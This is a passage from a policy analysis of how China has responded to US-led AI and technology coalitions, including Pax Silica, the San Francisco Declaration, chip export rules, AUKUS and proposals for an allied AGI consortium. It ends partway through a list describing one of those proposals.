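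The AI incident channel fits both readings. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, during the original containment policy, and enemies need a way to explain accidents more than friends do. Better evidence that Beijing wants a settlement would be a step that benefits China only if the United States shows restraint, such as repealing the rare earth controls or letting Chinese AI companies depend on the H200. Beijing has not repealed the controls, and it was still holding back the H200 in May. On balance its conduct looks more like buying time, but a leader who is 90 percent sure that US policy is containment has reason to buy time and explore a settlement simultaneously.

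Fear of American AI may also have led Beijing to negotiate. In spring 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, gave a limited release to Claude Mythos, a model that was very good at finding weaknesses in software. Lee writes that Chinese officials first treated it as hype or a pretext for denying China access, then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. By July, Xiao notes, Xi had devoted one of the four parts of a keynote speech to AI safety, and the heads of the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Z.ai had begun to discuss AGI in public.

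One model release seems to have considerably raised Beijing's estimate of the danger of American AI, without any obvious change in its view of American intentions. This counts against the claim that Beijing had already taken that danger into account. It also counts somewhat against the qualitative-escalation argument, because Beijing responded to a greater danger by agreeing to talk. A consortium might also lead Beijing to talk, though talks would be harder to arrange around a project whose members had joined to keep China out.

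### What a consortium could now disrupt

In October 2022 the two governments barely cooperated on AI. By December 2026 they had an AI dialogue, an incident channel and joint work on military crisis communications, as well as the trade truce. The argument that Beijing is already convinced US policy is containment covers only the hostile steps a consortium might provoke, and leaves out the cooperation Beijing could end.

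Beijing has ended cooperation of this kind before. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended work with Washington on climate change and illegal drugs. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Washington had supported Taiwan for decades, so Chinese leaders learned little about American intentions on either occasion and were punishing the act itself. They could respond to a consortium in the same way, even if it barely changed their belief that Washington is trying to contain China.

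An allied project to reach AGI before China would be a very clear case of "seeking unilateral absolute advantage", and Beijing would have grounds to call it a breach of what the presidents had agreed. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says the May summit was mainly meant to reaffirm the pledge from Busan that neither side would take steps the other saw as major escalations, although the two sides apparently did not reaffirm it.

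On the other hand, Beijing did not break off talks in 2026 despite sanctions, new chip restrictions and the Treasury's draft investment ban. An incident channel would also become more useful to China if the United States and its allies were building AGI together. Godek and Elmgren find in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that past dialogues have lasted when meetings were regular, the scope was narrow and both sides saw some value in them. Their model is the maritime safety talks between the two militaries, which Beijing cancelled in 2022 and which resumed in 2024. So Beijing might well keep the AI channel, or return to it, and show its anger in other ways, such as letting the rare earth truce lapse.

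The channel's value is still unclear because neither government has publicly defined its purpose. It would matter most in the kind of accident Xiao describes, in which an AI system fails, the other country mistakes the failure for an attack, and officials have little time to find out what happened. If a consortium sped up the development of powerful AI, it would make such accidents more dangerous, and losing the channel at the same time would be especially harmful. Governments that wanted both the consortium and the channel could reduce this risk by timing the announcement carefully. If they announced a consortium in the weeks before 10 January, when the truce comes up for renewal, Beijing could retaliate simply by letting its controls return.

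## Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Since December 2025 the United States has led Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries that want to secure the supply chains behind AI. China is not a member. The group is not an AGI consortium, and no government has founded anything like one. In mid-November 2026 ten of the members signed a new security pact, and a day later Washington unilaterally tightened its chip controls. Beijing repeated a familiar line about openness in response to the pact, but it responded to the chip rule with a threat.

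### What members sign up to

ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington technology think tank, lists seven governments that signed the founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, a Spanish analysis that dates the signing to 11 December 2025, adds the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to the founders and lists Taiwan, the European Union and Canada as guests. Elcano may have counted governments that attended without signing, because the Hudson Institute (2026) reports that Qatar and the UAE joined later as the eighth and ninth signatories.

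The name Pax Silica follows the pattern of Pax Romana, Pax Britannica and Pax Americana, each a period of peace under one dominant power. An American official quoted by LatestLY, an Indian news site, described the group more modestly as "a positive-sum partnership" and denied that it was about isolating others.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short, and most of its verbs are soft. The members affirm, recognise, encourage, seek and endeavour. Their aims are to:

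- reduce "excessive dependencies" and find reliable suppliers;
- work together on minerals, energy, chips, networks and data centres;
- coordinate against dumping, overcapacity and other "non-market practices";
- cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technology.

The passages on dumping and sensitive technology are plainly about China, although the declaration never names it. But the word "respective" leaves each government to write its own export controls, as Japan and the Netherlands did in 2023. The members did not agree on a list of controlled goods, a budget, a staff, a deadline or a penalty for doing nothing.

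They also agreed to encourage partnerships on "frontier foundation models", the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The declaration comes no closer to joint AI development than this, one item in a long list. They did not commit to pooling chips or money, or to training a model together.

### From seven signatories to 35

Pax Silica grew quickly. India signed in February 2026, on the last day of an international AI summit it hosted. Bhandari (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, had not expected India to join so soon. Despite French reservations, the EU signed on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August the declaration had 25 signatories, several of which, such as India and Singapore, are not US treaty allies.

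American officials presented a second document, the AI Opportunity Statement, in June. A Pax Silica meeting took place at the US Institute of Peace in Washington the same week (The National, 2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. According to ITIF, it also covers wider access to AI and the digital infrastructure AI needs. Thirty-five countries signed it, including some outside Pax Silica.

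The growth from seven members to 25 shows that many governments want good relations with Washington on AI, which Chinese strategists presumably knew. It is weak evidence of how many would accept losses for an American-led project, because the signatories have not sacrificed much so far. A government can sign both texts, keep its trade with China and change none of its laws. The growth therefore contradicts the Chinese strategists whom Wuthnow and Ji studied less than it appears to. They expected most states to refuse to sacrifice relations with China for what Washington could offer.

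### Beijing's first replies

Beijing's first public response was mild. On 12 December 2025, an AFP reporter described the new agreement as a way to avoid depending on China for rare earths and asked for a comment. According to the transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on December 12, 2025* (2025), Guo replied in two sentences that the ministry had noted the report and that all parties should follow market principles and "jointly keep the global industrial and supply chains stable".

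At the same briefing, another reporter asked about an American seizure of a tanker carrying Venezuelan oil and sanctions on six more ships, one of them flagged in Hong Kong. Guo was willing to criticise Washington on this question, saying that China opposed "unilateral illicit sanctions and long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's phrase for American law applied abroad.

Beijing may have replied mildly because Pax Silica gave it little new evidence about American intentions. After China's rare earth controls of 2025, many governments would have looked for other suppliers whether or not Washington meant to contain China. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the launch was 1.2 times as likely if American policy was containment as if it was not. The leader who starts out 90 percent sure then moves only to about 91.5 percent. An undecided leader would move only from 50 percent to about 55, and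 so might also have replied mildly.

Beijing's language became a little firmer in 2026 as Washington added more groups. In February, after reports that the US planned a trading bloc in critical minerals, the foreign ministry said it opposed any country setting up exclusive blocs to disrupt the economic order, according to Global Times' *China opposes setting 'exclusive blocs' that undermine global trade order* (2026). On 16 July, three weeks after the AI Opportunity Statement, spokesperson Lin Jian said China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference and conducting technological blockade", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026). He was answering a question about claims that China wanted to dominate AI, and he did not mention Pax Silica.

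The phrases Chinese spokespeople used in response to Pax Silica are older than the group itself. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 already opposed drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive groups in AI, so the spokespeople were applying a position Beijing had held for more than two years.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

In July 2026, Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and gave the keynote speech at a large annual AI conference in Shanghai. The speech's title, in the bilingual transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, translates roughly as "Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global AI Governance System".

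Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the same Shanghai conference in July 2025, more than four months before Pax Silica existed, and Xi promoted it to Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. These dates don't support the idea that China created it in response to Pax Silica. The launch date doesn't either, since the conference had taken place in July in each of the previous three years.

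Both governments were probably already competing to set the terms on which other countries use AI, and each would probably have built something without the other's latest move. If an American policy did prompt Li's proposal, one from before Pax Silica is a better candidate. Li made the proposal three days after the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that promised to export American AI to allies. Three days is too short to design an international body, although the plan had been in preparation for months and Beijing could have guessed its direction.

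Pax Silica could still have affected how fast Beijing moved or how hard it recruited. Drafts of the organisation's founding documents from before and after December 2025 would help settle this if they were published. Until then, the organisation belongs with the third round of China's chip fund, as something Beijing would very likely have done anyway. It is also not a countermeasure in the strict sense, because it does not directly harm the United States.

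The clearer reaction was Washington's to Beijing. In August the State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they would probably lose their place in the American-led coalition if they joined China's competing framework, presumably Xi's new organisation. ChinaTechNews.com's *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides in AI race* (2026) relays passages from the draft, which Reuters had seen. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the State Department wrote, urging countries to "choose deliberately". It also described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment and not just a subscription.

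That is hard to reconcile with the official's denial, eight months earlier, that the club was about isolating others. It also suggests that Washington saw the same weakness in its coalition that a Chinese strategist would, which is that members had joined because joining required nothing of them. However, Reuters saw only a draft, and officials often soften such letters or never send them.

Lin Jian replied on 19 August that China firmly opposed taking sides and bloc confrontation in AI, Xinhua reported. Lin said every country had the right to choose its partners according to its own conditions and needs, and hoped that all sides would give up zero-sum thinking and respect each country's digital sovereignty. This was firmer than Guo's two sentences in December, as one would expect, since the letter, unlike the declaration, asked countries to give up something with China.

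It also bypassed Washington to appeal to the 35 governments. Beijing benefits when countries join both camps, because each one makes the American camp less exclusive. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a November commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites a CSIS finding that many middle powers are "joining everything". A Chinese diplomat who wants this to continue has good reason not to denounce Pax Silica's members, whatever Beijing thinks of the group.

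Beijing showed the same restraint in September, when the American embassy in Panama presented a trial system for checking the origin and custody of cargo for AI infrastructure, including chips and critical minerals. Some commentators called the system part of a technology blockade of China. In Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026), Guo called for open and inclusive AI and promised to work with Latin American countries, but made no threats.

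### Two days in November

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain.

The new declaration goes further than the founding one, mostly in scope. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a detailed report by a Chinese news site, explains that the signatories tied economic security directly to national security and agreed to cooperate against economic coercion and supply disruptions. Their definition of "sensitive technologies" takes in software, materials and know-how, as well as the parts and machinery needed to produce them. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, logistics, communications, energy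 and digital platforms. The State Department also proposed five working groups:

1. policies that favour innovation;
2. the use of AI in important industries;
3. supply chain cooperation;
4. a supply chain security centre;
5. the security and resilience of technology.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state responsible for the initiative, told the *Financial Times* that the technology used to design a chip, the machines that make it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries. He considered the declaration important because its signatories now treated the security of all of these as a shared responsibility. But they have not adopted a common control list or bound themselves to restrict exports to China.

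The definitions were broad, and some EU members wanted clearer criteria because they feared that Washington would use supply chain security to press them into new technology restrictions. They had reason to be wary, since in early 2025 the Biden administration had proposed limits on AI chip exports that treated some EU countries better than others, though the Trump administration dropped the plan before it took effect. The Commission did not get its mandate to sign in time for the ceremony, but American officials expected it to sign within days, along with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands.

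On 16 November a Chinese reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning whether the agreement would affect the coming meeting between Trump and Xi. In the full answer published by China News Service, Mao said AI was the common wealth of humanity, and nobody should draw ideological lines in it or form closed and exclusive "small circles". On the meeting, Mao said only that the two sides were in communication.

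Later that day, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Earlier controls mainly covered shipments, which left a gap that Chinese AI companies had been using. For example, a data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them over the internet to a developer in Hangzhou, who could train a model on them without any chip entering China.

Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, explained in November 2026 that under the new rule exporters need a licence for advanced AI chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for shipments to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because the department saw a high risk that chips would reach China through them. Singapore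 had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before, but this evidently did not exempt it.

Chinese companies stand to lose a lot. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI start-ups, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost remote access entirely. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

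Both Chinese ministries responded on 17 November. Guo called the rule typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction, and said China would take necessary steps to protect its interests. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry's warning that if Washington insisted on going its own way, China would "take countermeasures to firmly safeguard its national sovereignty, security and development interests".

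| | San Francisco Declaration | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 15 November | 16 November |
| Who acted | Ten governments | The United States alone |
| Legal force | Shared principles and working groups | Binding on exporters |
| Immediate cost to Chinese companies | None | Less access to advanced chips abroad |
| What Beijing said | AI should have no closed, exclusive circles | "Economic coercion", with a threat of countermeasures |
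| What Beijing had done by early December | Apparently nothing | Apparently nothing |

### Why the answers differed

On both days China had the same leaders, presumably with the same opinion of American intentions, and the same trade truce and summit to protect, so none of these can explain why Beijing responded more mildly to the declaration than to the rule. The most obvious difference is that only the rule would hurt Chinese companies immediately.

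Both ministries also complained that the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed. Mao did not make that complaint about the declaration, even though the question linked it to the summit. Beijing seems to see new American restrictions as breaches of the truce, but not American agreements with other countries, at least while those agreements stay vague.

The declaration is fair evidence for the argument that Beijing is already convinced that US policy is containment. The United States signed a formal AI security pact with nine partners four days before a summit, and Beijing barely reacted, as one would expect if its belief in containment could not grow any stronger. But the argument also implies that Beijing should have reacted just as mildly to the rule, and it responded to that with a threat. How much each measure hurt China explains both responses, while the already-convinced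 argument explains only the response to the declaration.

The qualitative-escalation argument also fails if it means that Beijing will react sharply whenever allies formally join, because allies had joined in writing without provoking a sharp reaction. China did put heavy pressure on Japan and the Netherlands in 2023, but those governments were restricting sales of machines that Chinese factories needed. Allied participation seems to have mattered to Beijing when the allies could withhold something China needed.

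The first weakness in the comparison is that the commerce ministry has not carried out its threat. It made the threat conditional and said in the same statement that it hoped to resolve the matter through consultation. The ministry does not always act on its warnings. It promised to respond to the affiliates rule and did so within ten days, but it has reserved the right to respond to American investment limits since 2023 and has not done so. If it takes no action this time, Beijing will have treated the two measures differently only in tone, which ministries choose partly for effect.

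Beijing also had a reason to be polite about the declaration that did not apply to the rule. China was about to host the yearly summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, all signatories, belong to that group, so attacking the declaration would have meant attacking China's guests. The reporter's question also invited reassurance about the summit, while the question to Guo the next day was only about the rule.

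State media were a little blunter after the guests had left. A Science and Technology Daily commentary on 24 November accused Washington of "bloc politics" and of turning supply chains into "instruments of strategic competition". It also mentioned "attempts to contain China", although its evidence concerned export controls. The newspaper published the 2018 series on China's technological weak points, so its editors know what a serious threat to supply looks like. The commentary dismissed the declaration's principles as feeble and quoted Elcano's remark that Pax Silica was "still without an implementation mechanism". It was written in English for foreign readers, so it is weak evidence of what officials think, but contempt for the pact would explain Mao's calm at least as well as politeness would.

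The declaration deals with ports, minerals and working groups, not a joint AGI project. Beijing's calm about it is therefore also poor evidence of how it would react if the same ten governments announced that they meant to reach AGI first. The text's term "super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI, though a reader in Beijing might take it to mean an AGI project. The European Commission asked for an explanation of the term during the negotiations, and a footnote in the published version states that for some participants it means artificial intelligence. Mao's answer treated the declaration as an agreement about AI in general. Washington also used the term in the title of the remote-access rule, which does not involve governments building AGI together either.

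The fifth working group, on the security of technology, could be a harder test. If it drew up a common control list and members wrote that list into their own laws, China would face an allied pact that also limited what it could buy. Beijing would probably act before the list appeared. Its diplomats could start warning off South Korea, Singapore or the EU as soon as officials began discussing which goods to include, much as they warned Japan over its draft rules in 2023.

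## AUKUS, a joint military technology project among allies

AUKUS is the closest existing case to a formal joint AGI project among allies. Australia, Britain and the United States announced the pact in September 2021 and agreed to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines and develop other military technology together. This goes much further than Pax Silica, whose members have promised one another little. Beijing protested far more loudly over AUKUS than over Pax Silica, and it fought the submarine plan at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. But Beijing formed no alliance in response, and by late 2022 it was repairing relations with Australia.

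### Submarines and shared technology

The pact has two parts, which officials call pillars. Pillar 1 covers Australia's planned nuclear-powered submarines, which would carry conventional weapons and could stay underwater far longer than diesel submarines. The leaders' founding text, the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Scott Morrison of Australia* (2021), described the submarines as a "joint endeavor" and gave the three governments 18 months to work out a plan.

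The Council on Foreign Relations' *AUKUS Explained* describes the plan that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States reached in March 2023. The United States would sell Australia three to five Virginia-class submarines in the early 2030s. A new type, combining British design with American technology, would enter service by the late 2030s, and Australia would be building its own by the early 2040s. Meanwhile, American and British submarines would start operating from Australia in rotation.

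The partners have since scaled down the sale. In May 2026 their defence ministers backed a plan for Australia to buy three used submarines instead of a mix of new and used ones, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' meeting held in Singapore*. Navy Leaders' *AUKUS Partners Announce Subs Switch And Uncrewed Systems Collaboration* reports that the first is due in 2032 and another every four years, so the third would arrive in 2040.

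Pillar 2 covers shared advanced technology. It began with cyber capabilities, AI, quantum technology and undersea equipment, and within a year the partners had added hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare, according to the White House's *Joint Leaders Statement to Mark One Year of AUKUS* (2022). The AI work is modest. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *AUKUS Anniversary Statement* gives the example of algorithms that process data from sonar buoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, warns that Pillar 2 may produce experiments without consistently giving the armed forces anything they can use.

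Although Pillar 2 includes AI, Pillar 1 is the better model for an allied consortium. Under Pillar 1, the United States shares one of its most closely guarded technologies, and all three countries commit for decades to building one thing together.

### What Beijing said

Beijing was already accusing Washington of containment before the AUKUS announcement. Seven weeks earlier, on 26 July 2021, Vice Foreign Minister Xie Feng told US Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman that American talk of competing and cooperating with China was a "thinly veiled attempt to contain and suppress China". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) used the phrase in the headline of its account.

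AUKUS still drew an unusually angry response from Beijing. The day after the announcement, spokesperson Zhao Lijian called the submarine plan "extremely irresponsible" and said it would fuel an arms race and harm efforts to stop nuclear weapons spreading, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on September 16, 2021* (2021). The Diplomat's *China's AUKUS Response Highlights Beijing's Bunker Mentality* (2021) judged that nothing had drawn "such a howl from Chinese officialdom" since China lost an international case over the South China Sea to the Philippines in 2016. The South China Morning Post reported that, within hours of the announcement, the nationalist tabloid Global Times quoted an unnamed military expert who warned that Australia could become a target for a nuclear strike.

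Some of Beijing's criticism was routine. Zhao also condemned any "closed and exclusive clique", and Mao Ning used nearly the same words about the San Francisco Declaration five years later. Australia had infuriated France by cancelling a large order for French submarines in order to join AUKUS, but The Economist's *How AUKUS is viewed from Beijing* (2021) found that Beijing avoided loud expressions of solidarity with Paris.

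Most Chinese specialists thought AUKUS was aimed at China. The China Project's *Why China is genuinely worried about AUKUS* (2021) describes the fear in China as real and cites a retired general who thought it "obvious at a glance" that the pact was meant to contain China's rise. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *China and AUKUS*, Jian Zhang of UNSW Canberra finds that Chinese security analysts overwhelmingly saw the pact as an anti-China military clique and a step toward an Asian version of NATO. Li Haidong, a professor at the university that trains China's diplomats, compared AUKUS to NATO's expansion toward Russia and warned that China must not become "another Russia".

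Chinese analysts differed more over how dangerous AUKUS was. A researcher at the Pangoal Institute, a Beijing think tank, argued that it filled a gap left by the Quad, a looser group of the United States, Japan, Australia and India with little potential for military cooperation. According to Amber Wang in the South China Morning Post, Hu Fengsheng, a military researcher, wrote in a journal affiliated with the foreign ministry that neither group was cohesive enough to become another NATO. Hu may have been trying to reassure Chinese readers.

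### The fight at the nuclear agency

China's main action against AUKUS was a legal and diplomatic campaign at the IAEA. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the agency's inspectors track their nuclear material. However, the standard inspection agreement lets a government remove material from routine inspection while that material powers a submarine. No country had ever used this exception. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, called the inspection question "very tricky". Within two weeks of the AUKUS announcement, a reporter from Chinese state television asked about his remark at a foreign ministry briefing, according to the ministry's transcript of 29 September 2021.

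According to Zhang, the campaign developed in several steps:

1. From November 2021, at China's request, the agency's governing board debated the submarines as a separate agenda item.
2. In July 2022 two Chinese institutes with ties to the state published a report of some 12,000 words called "A dangerous conspiracy". It argued that supplying weapons-grade uranium to Australia would set a dangerous precedent.
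3. In September 2022 China submitted a paper to the board accusing Grossi of overstepping his duties and writing a misleading report. It wanted all the agency's members to settle the matter through talks between governments.
4. Later that month, at the agency's annual conference, the AUKUS countries withdrew an amendment about the submarines after China opposed it. Other members reportedly blocked a resolution that China had sponsored.

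China had some reason for concern. Malaysia's prime minister pointed out that if China wanted to help North Korea buy nuclear-powered submarines, his country could hardly object after accepting AUKUS. But Lewis (2021), in *Is the AUKUS alliance meaningful or merely provocation?*, thought the project could strengthen the rules against nuclear weapons, and Grossi reported that he was satisfied with how the three governments were working with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

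China's preferred process would have let it try to delay the submarines indefinitely, because every member would have had a say. China's ambassador to the agency described the attack on Grossi as a "non-typical measure". This campaign is the only response that clearly would not have happened without AUKUS. Under the strict definition it is hardly a countermeasure, since it took up the three governments' time and caused them some embarrassment but did not stop the project.

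### Steps that had other causes

On 16 September 2021, the day after the AUKUS announcement, China applied to join the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact that includes Australia and Japan. The timing made the application look like a reply, but Zhao said on 17 September that it had "no connection" with AUKUS. According to the ministry's transcript, he said China had stated almost a year earlier that it would consider joining and had held informal talks with members since. His account is plausible, because such an application takes more than a day to prepare. Beijing may still have chosen the day to draw a contrast with AUKUS, and Zhao drew one himself when he said the United States and Australia were pushing for "wars and destruction". But the application seems unlikely to have been meant as punishment for Australia, because every existing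 member must agree before a new one can join, so it gave Australia a veto over something China wanted.

China's security agreement with Solomon Islands, signed in April 2022, is harder to attribute to AUKUS. It let the islands' government ask for Chinese police and soldiers, which alarmed Australia, long the islands' main security partner. The agreement came seven months after AUKUS was announced, but the islands had already switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China in 2019, and riots in the capital in November 2021 had left the government looking for more protection. Zhang, writing after the agreement, lists only the nuclear diplomacy among China's actions against AUKUS. AUKUS may have made a foothold in the Pacific more attractive to Beijing, but events in the islands created the opportunity. Later in 2022, China offered a wider agreement to ten Pacific states, which did not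 accept it.

The evidence is thinnest on military planning. Magnier, in *China's answer to Aukus alliance?*, reported that current and former officials and military experts thought Beijing would probably enlarge its fleet of nuclear submarines. China was already building up its navy on a very large scale, so new submarines alone would not confirm the forecast. Confirming it would take a plan or budget that changed after September 2021, and none seems to be public. Li (2022), in *ASEAN's responses to AUKUS*, considered a regional arms race likely, but only in certain areas and on a limited scale.

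China also did not build a rival bloc. In February 2022 it and Russia issued a joint statement that expressed serious concern about AUKUS, but the two had already been drawing closer for years. In an April 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Yan Xuetong and Sun Xuefeng of Tsinghua University write that Beijing wants a security order without military alliances and presents its partnership with Russia as proof that great powers can do without them. A government with that policy would probably not form a counter-alliance even if it felt badly threatened, so we can infer little from the absence of one about how provoked China was.

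China competed to sway opinion in Southeast Asia. Li finds that Indonesia and Malaysia worried openly about AUKUS, while Singapore, Vietnam and the Philippines were broadly supportive. ASEAN, the region's ten-member association, never agreed on a common position and within a year had cautiously accepted the pact. Security & Defence PLuS's *To Exclude or Not to Exclude* argues that exclusiveness helped the three partners build trust but risked making them look like outside powers trying to dominate the region. China's complaints targeted this weakness, and they would probably work better against an AGI project that claimed to act for all of humanity.

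### The thaw with Australia

Relations between Beijing and Canberra were already terrible when AUKUS began. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid, China restricted imports of its barley, wine, coal and several other goods. No new trade restriction appears to have followed AUKUS.

Instead, China lifted the restrictions. Australia elected a Labor government in May 2022, and Xi met its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that November. Labor kept AUKUS and announced the detailed submarine plan with Biden in March 2023. Chinese newspapers "erupted in a fury", The Wire reported, but China removed its barley duties in August 2023 and its wine duties in March 2024. Laurenceson (2023), who directs an Australian institute that studies relations with China, described Beijing's official approach as "much grumbling about Aukus but not much else". He noted that the two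 governments were fully aware of their disputes when they agreed in 2022 to re-engage.

Laurenceson's account and the dates suggest that the thaw came more from the change of government and both sides' interest in trade than from any softening over the submarines. MP-IDSA, an Indian defence institute, describes Australia's policy as building deterrence with Western partners while trying to reset relations with Beijing. China had evidently decided it could tolerate both.

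Beijing also had little left to threaten Australia with. It had used much of its trade leverage in 2020, and it had spared iron ore because its own steel mills needed it. Once a government has imposed most of the penalties it can without much harm to itself, it will look calm about a new provocation even if it is alarmed.

### A new grievance at a low price

The argument that Beijing was already convinced the US was trying to contain it explains much of this. Xie's remark shows that Beijing made the accusation before AUKUS. Many of its complaints about AUKUS reused old phrases, and it did almost nothing to punish the allies that it would not have done anyway. The best evidence is the improvement in relations with Australia, because Beijing lifted existing penalties while AUKUS was moving ahead.

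But the argument also implies that China would react to AUKUS no more strongly than it had to earlier US policy, and it did react more strongly. Officials who had already concluded in July that the US was pursuing containment still protested unusually loudly in September and fought the project at length at the IAEA. They probably learned more about American allies than about American intentions. The United States was willing to share its reactor technology, and Australia was willing to break with France and take on a hugely expensive project. The strategists whom Wuthnow and Ji studied doubted that allies would make such sacrifices, and AUKUS was at least one example to the contrary.

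AUKUS therefore gives the qualitative-escalation argument moderate support. A formal military project among allies created a new grievance, with its own legal case and slogans, but the grievance did not lead to new kinds of pressure on any of the three economies. Some of the anger may also have come from surprise, since the governments had negotiated in secret, whereas people have discussed an allied AGI project openly for years.

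Australia's first submarine is not due until 2032, so AUKUS, like the San Francisco Declaration, does China little immediate harm. The pact is only now taking military form. Naval News' *AUKUS* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the partners named the USS Colorado as the first American submarine to join the rotation in Australia, starting in late 2027. China Military Online's *With US, UK deploying nuclear submarines to Australia* (2026) cites analysts who see a move from a paper agreement to a combat-ready force. Beijing had not responded with a countermeasure by early December. On 4 November an independent Australian inquiry called for an immediate end to the submarine project, and the next day an editorial in China Daily (2026) urged Australia to withdraw. Beijing still has some reason to hope that the project will collapse on its own.

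### Where the comparison breaks down

An allied AGI project would differ from AUKUS in ways that mostly point to a stronger Chinese response:

- **Speed.** Beijing has more than a decade to prepare for three second-hand submarines. If its leaders expected an AGI project to give a decisive lead within a few years, they could not safely wait to see whether it failed.
- **Scale.** All three boats will come from the US Navy, so selling them adds nothing to the allies' combined fleet. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that, according to the US Congressional Budget Office, the sale could shrink the American attack submarine fleet until the end of 2060. AGI developers could run many copies of a finished system, and a consortium's members would pool chips in order to finish sooner.
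- **Familiarity.** China has its own nuclear submarines and knows roughly what eight more in Australian hands could do. Nobody has fought or deterred a country with AGI.
- **A place to object.** The IAEA gave China rules to cite and a board to complain to. AI has no equivalent inspection agency, so Beijing would have to object through the United Nations or its own new AI organisation, or use economic pressure sooner.
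- **Leverage.** In 2021 China had not yet used its control of gallium and rare earths against Washington, so its restraint over AUKUS came from a government with fewer ways to retaliate.

However, Chinese officials who remember how slowly AUKUS has moved might discount the announcement of an AGI consortium until they saw its members hand over chips, money or staff. Five years after AUKUS was announced, its members are still trying to turn Pillar 2 experiments into equipment, and Australia has yet to receive a submarine.

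## Proposals for a joint AGI project

No government has founded an allied AGI project, but Chinese officials and experts have responded to at least one of the published proposals. Western writers have also debated how a threatened rival would act. A consortium could alarm Beijing far more than anything Washington has done so far, or hardly more at all, depending mostly on whether China's leaders expect AGI soon and whether they think American companies would hand it to Washington anyway.

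### Entente, Manhattan Project, partnership

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for an "entente" of democracies. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes and attacks the central passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Amodei's coalition would secure its own supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" while sharing the benefits with countries that supported it (the carrot). Isolated adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing with the democracies and accepted the benefits too. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed. The passage describes a common strategy but doesn't call for a joint laboratory.

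A month later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The commission suggested long-term government contracts for the leading AI and data centre companies. This would be a national project, with no role for allies.

President Trump made the same comparison in November 2025, when he signed an order creating the Genesis Mission. This Energy Department program is meant to speed up research by combining the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI. Because it is American and aims at scientific discovery, not AGI, even a sharp Chinese reaction to it would be weak evidence of how China would react to an allied AGI consortium.

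Haydn Belfield's plan is the only one of these that is a consortium in the full sense. Belfield lists the likely members as the United States, Britain, some European allies, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, along with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft and OpenAI. It would grow in five phases:

1. The governments agree on a pilot and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips before anyone has made them.
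2. They build a computing cluster, train a leading model on it with thorough risk assessments, and give the members access.
3. If the pilot works, they build a larger cluster and train a larger model, and repeat this every year or two.
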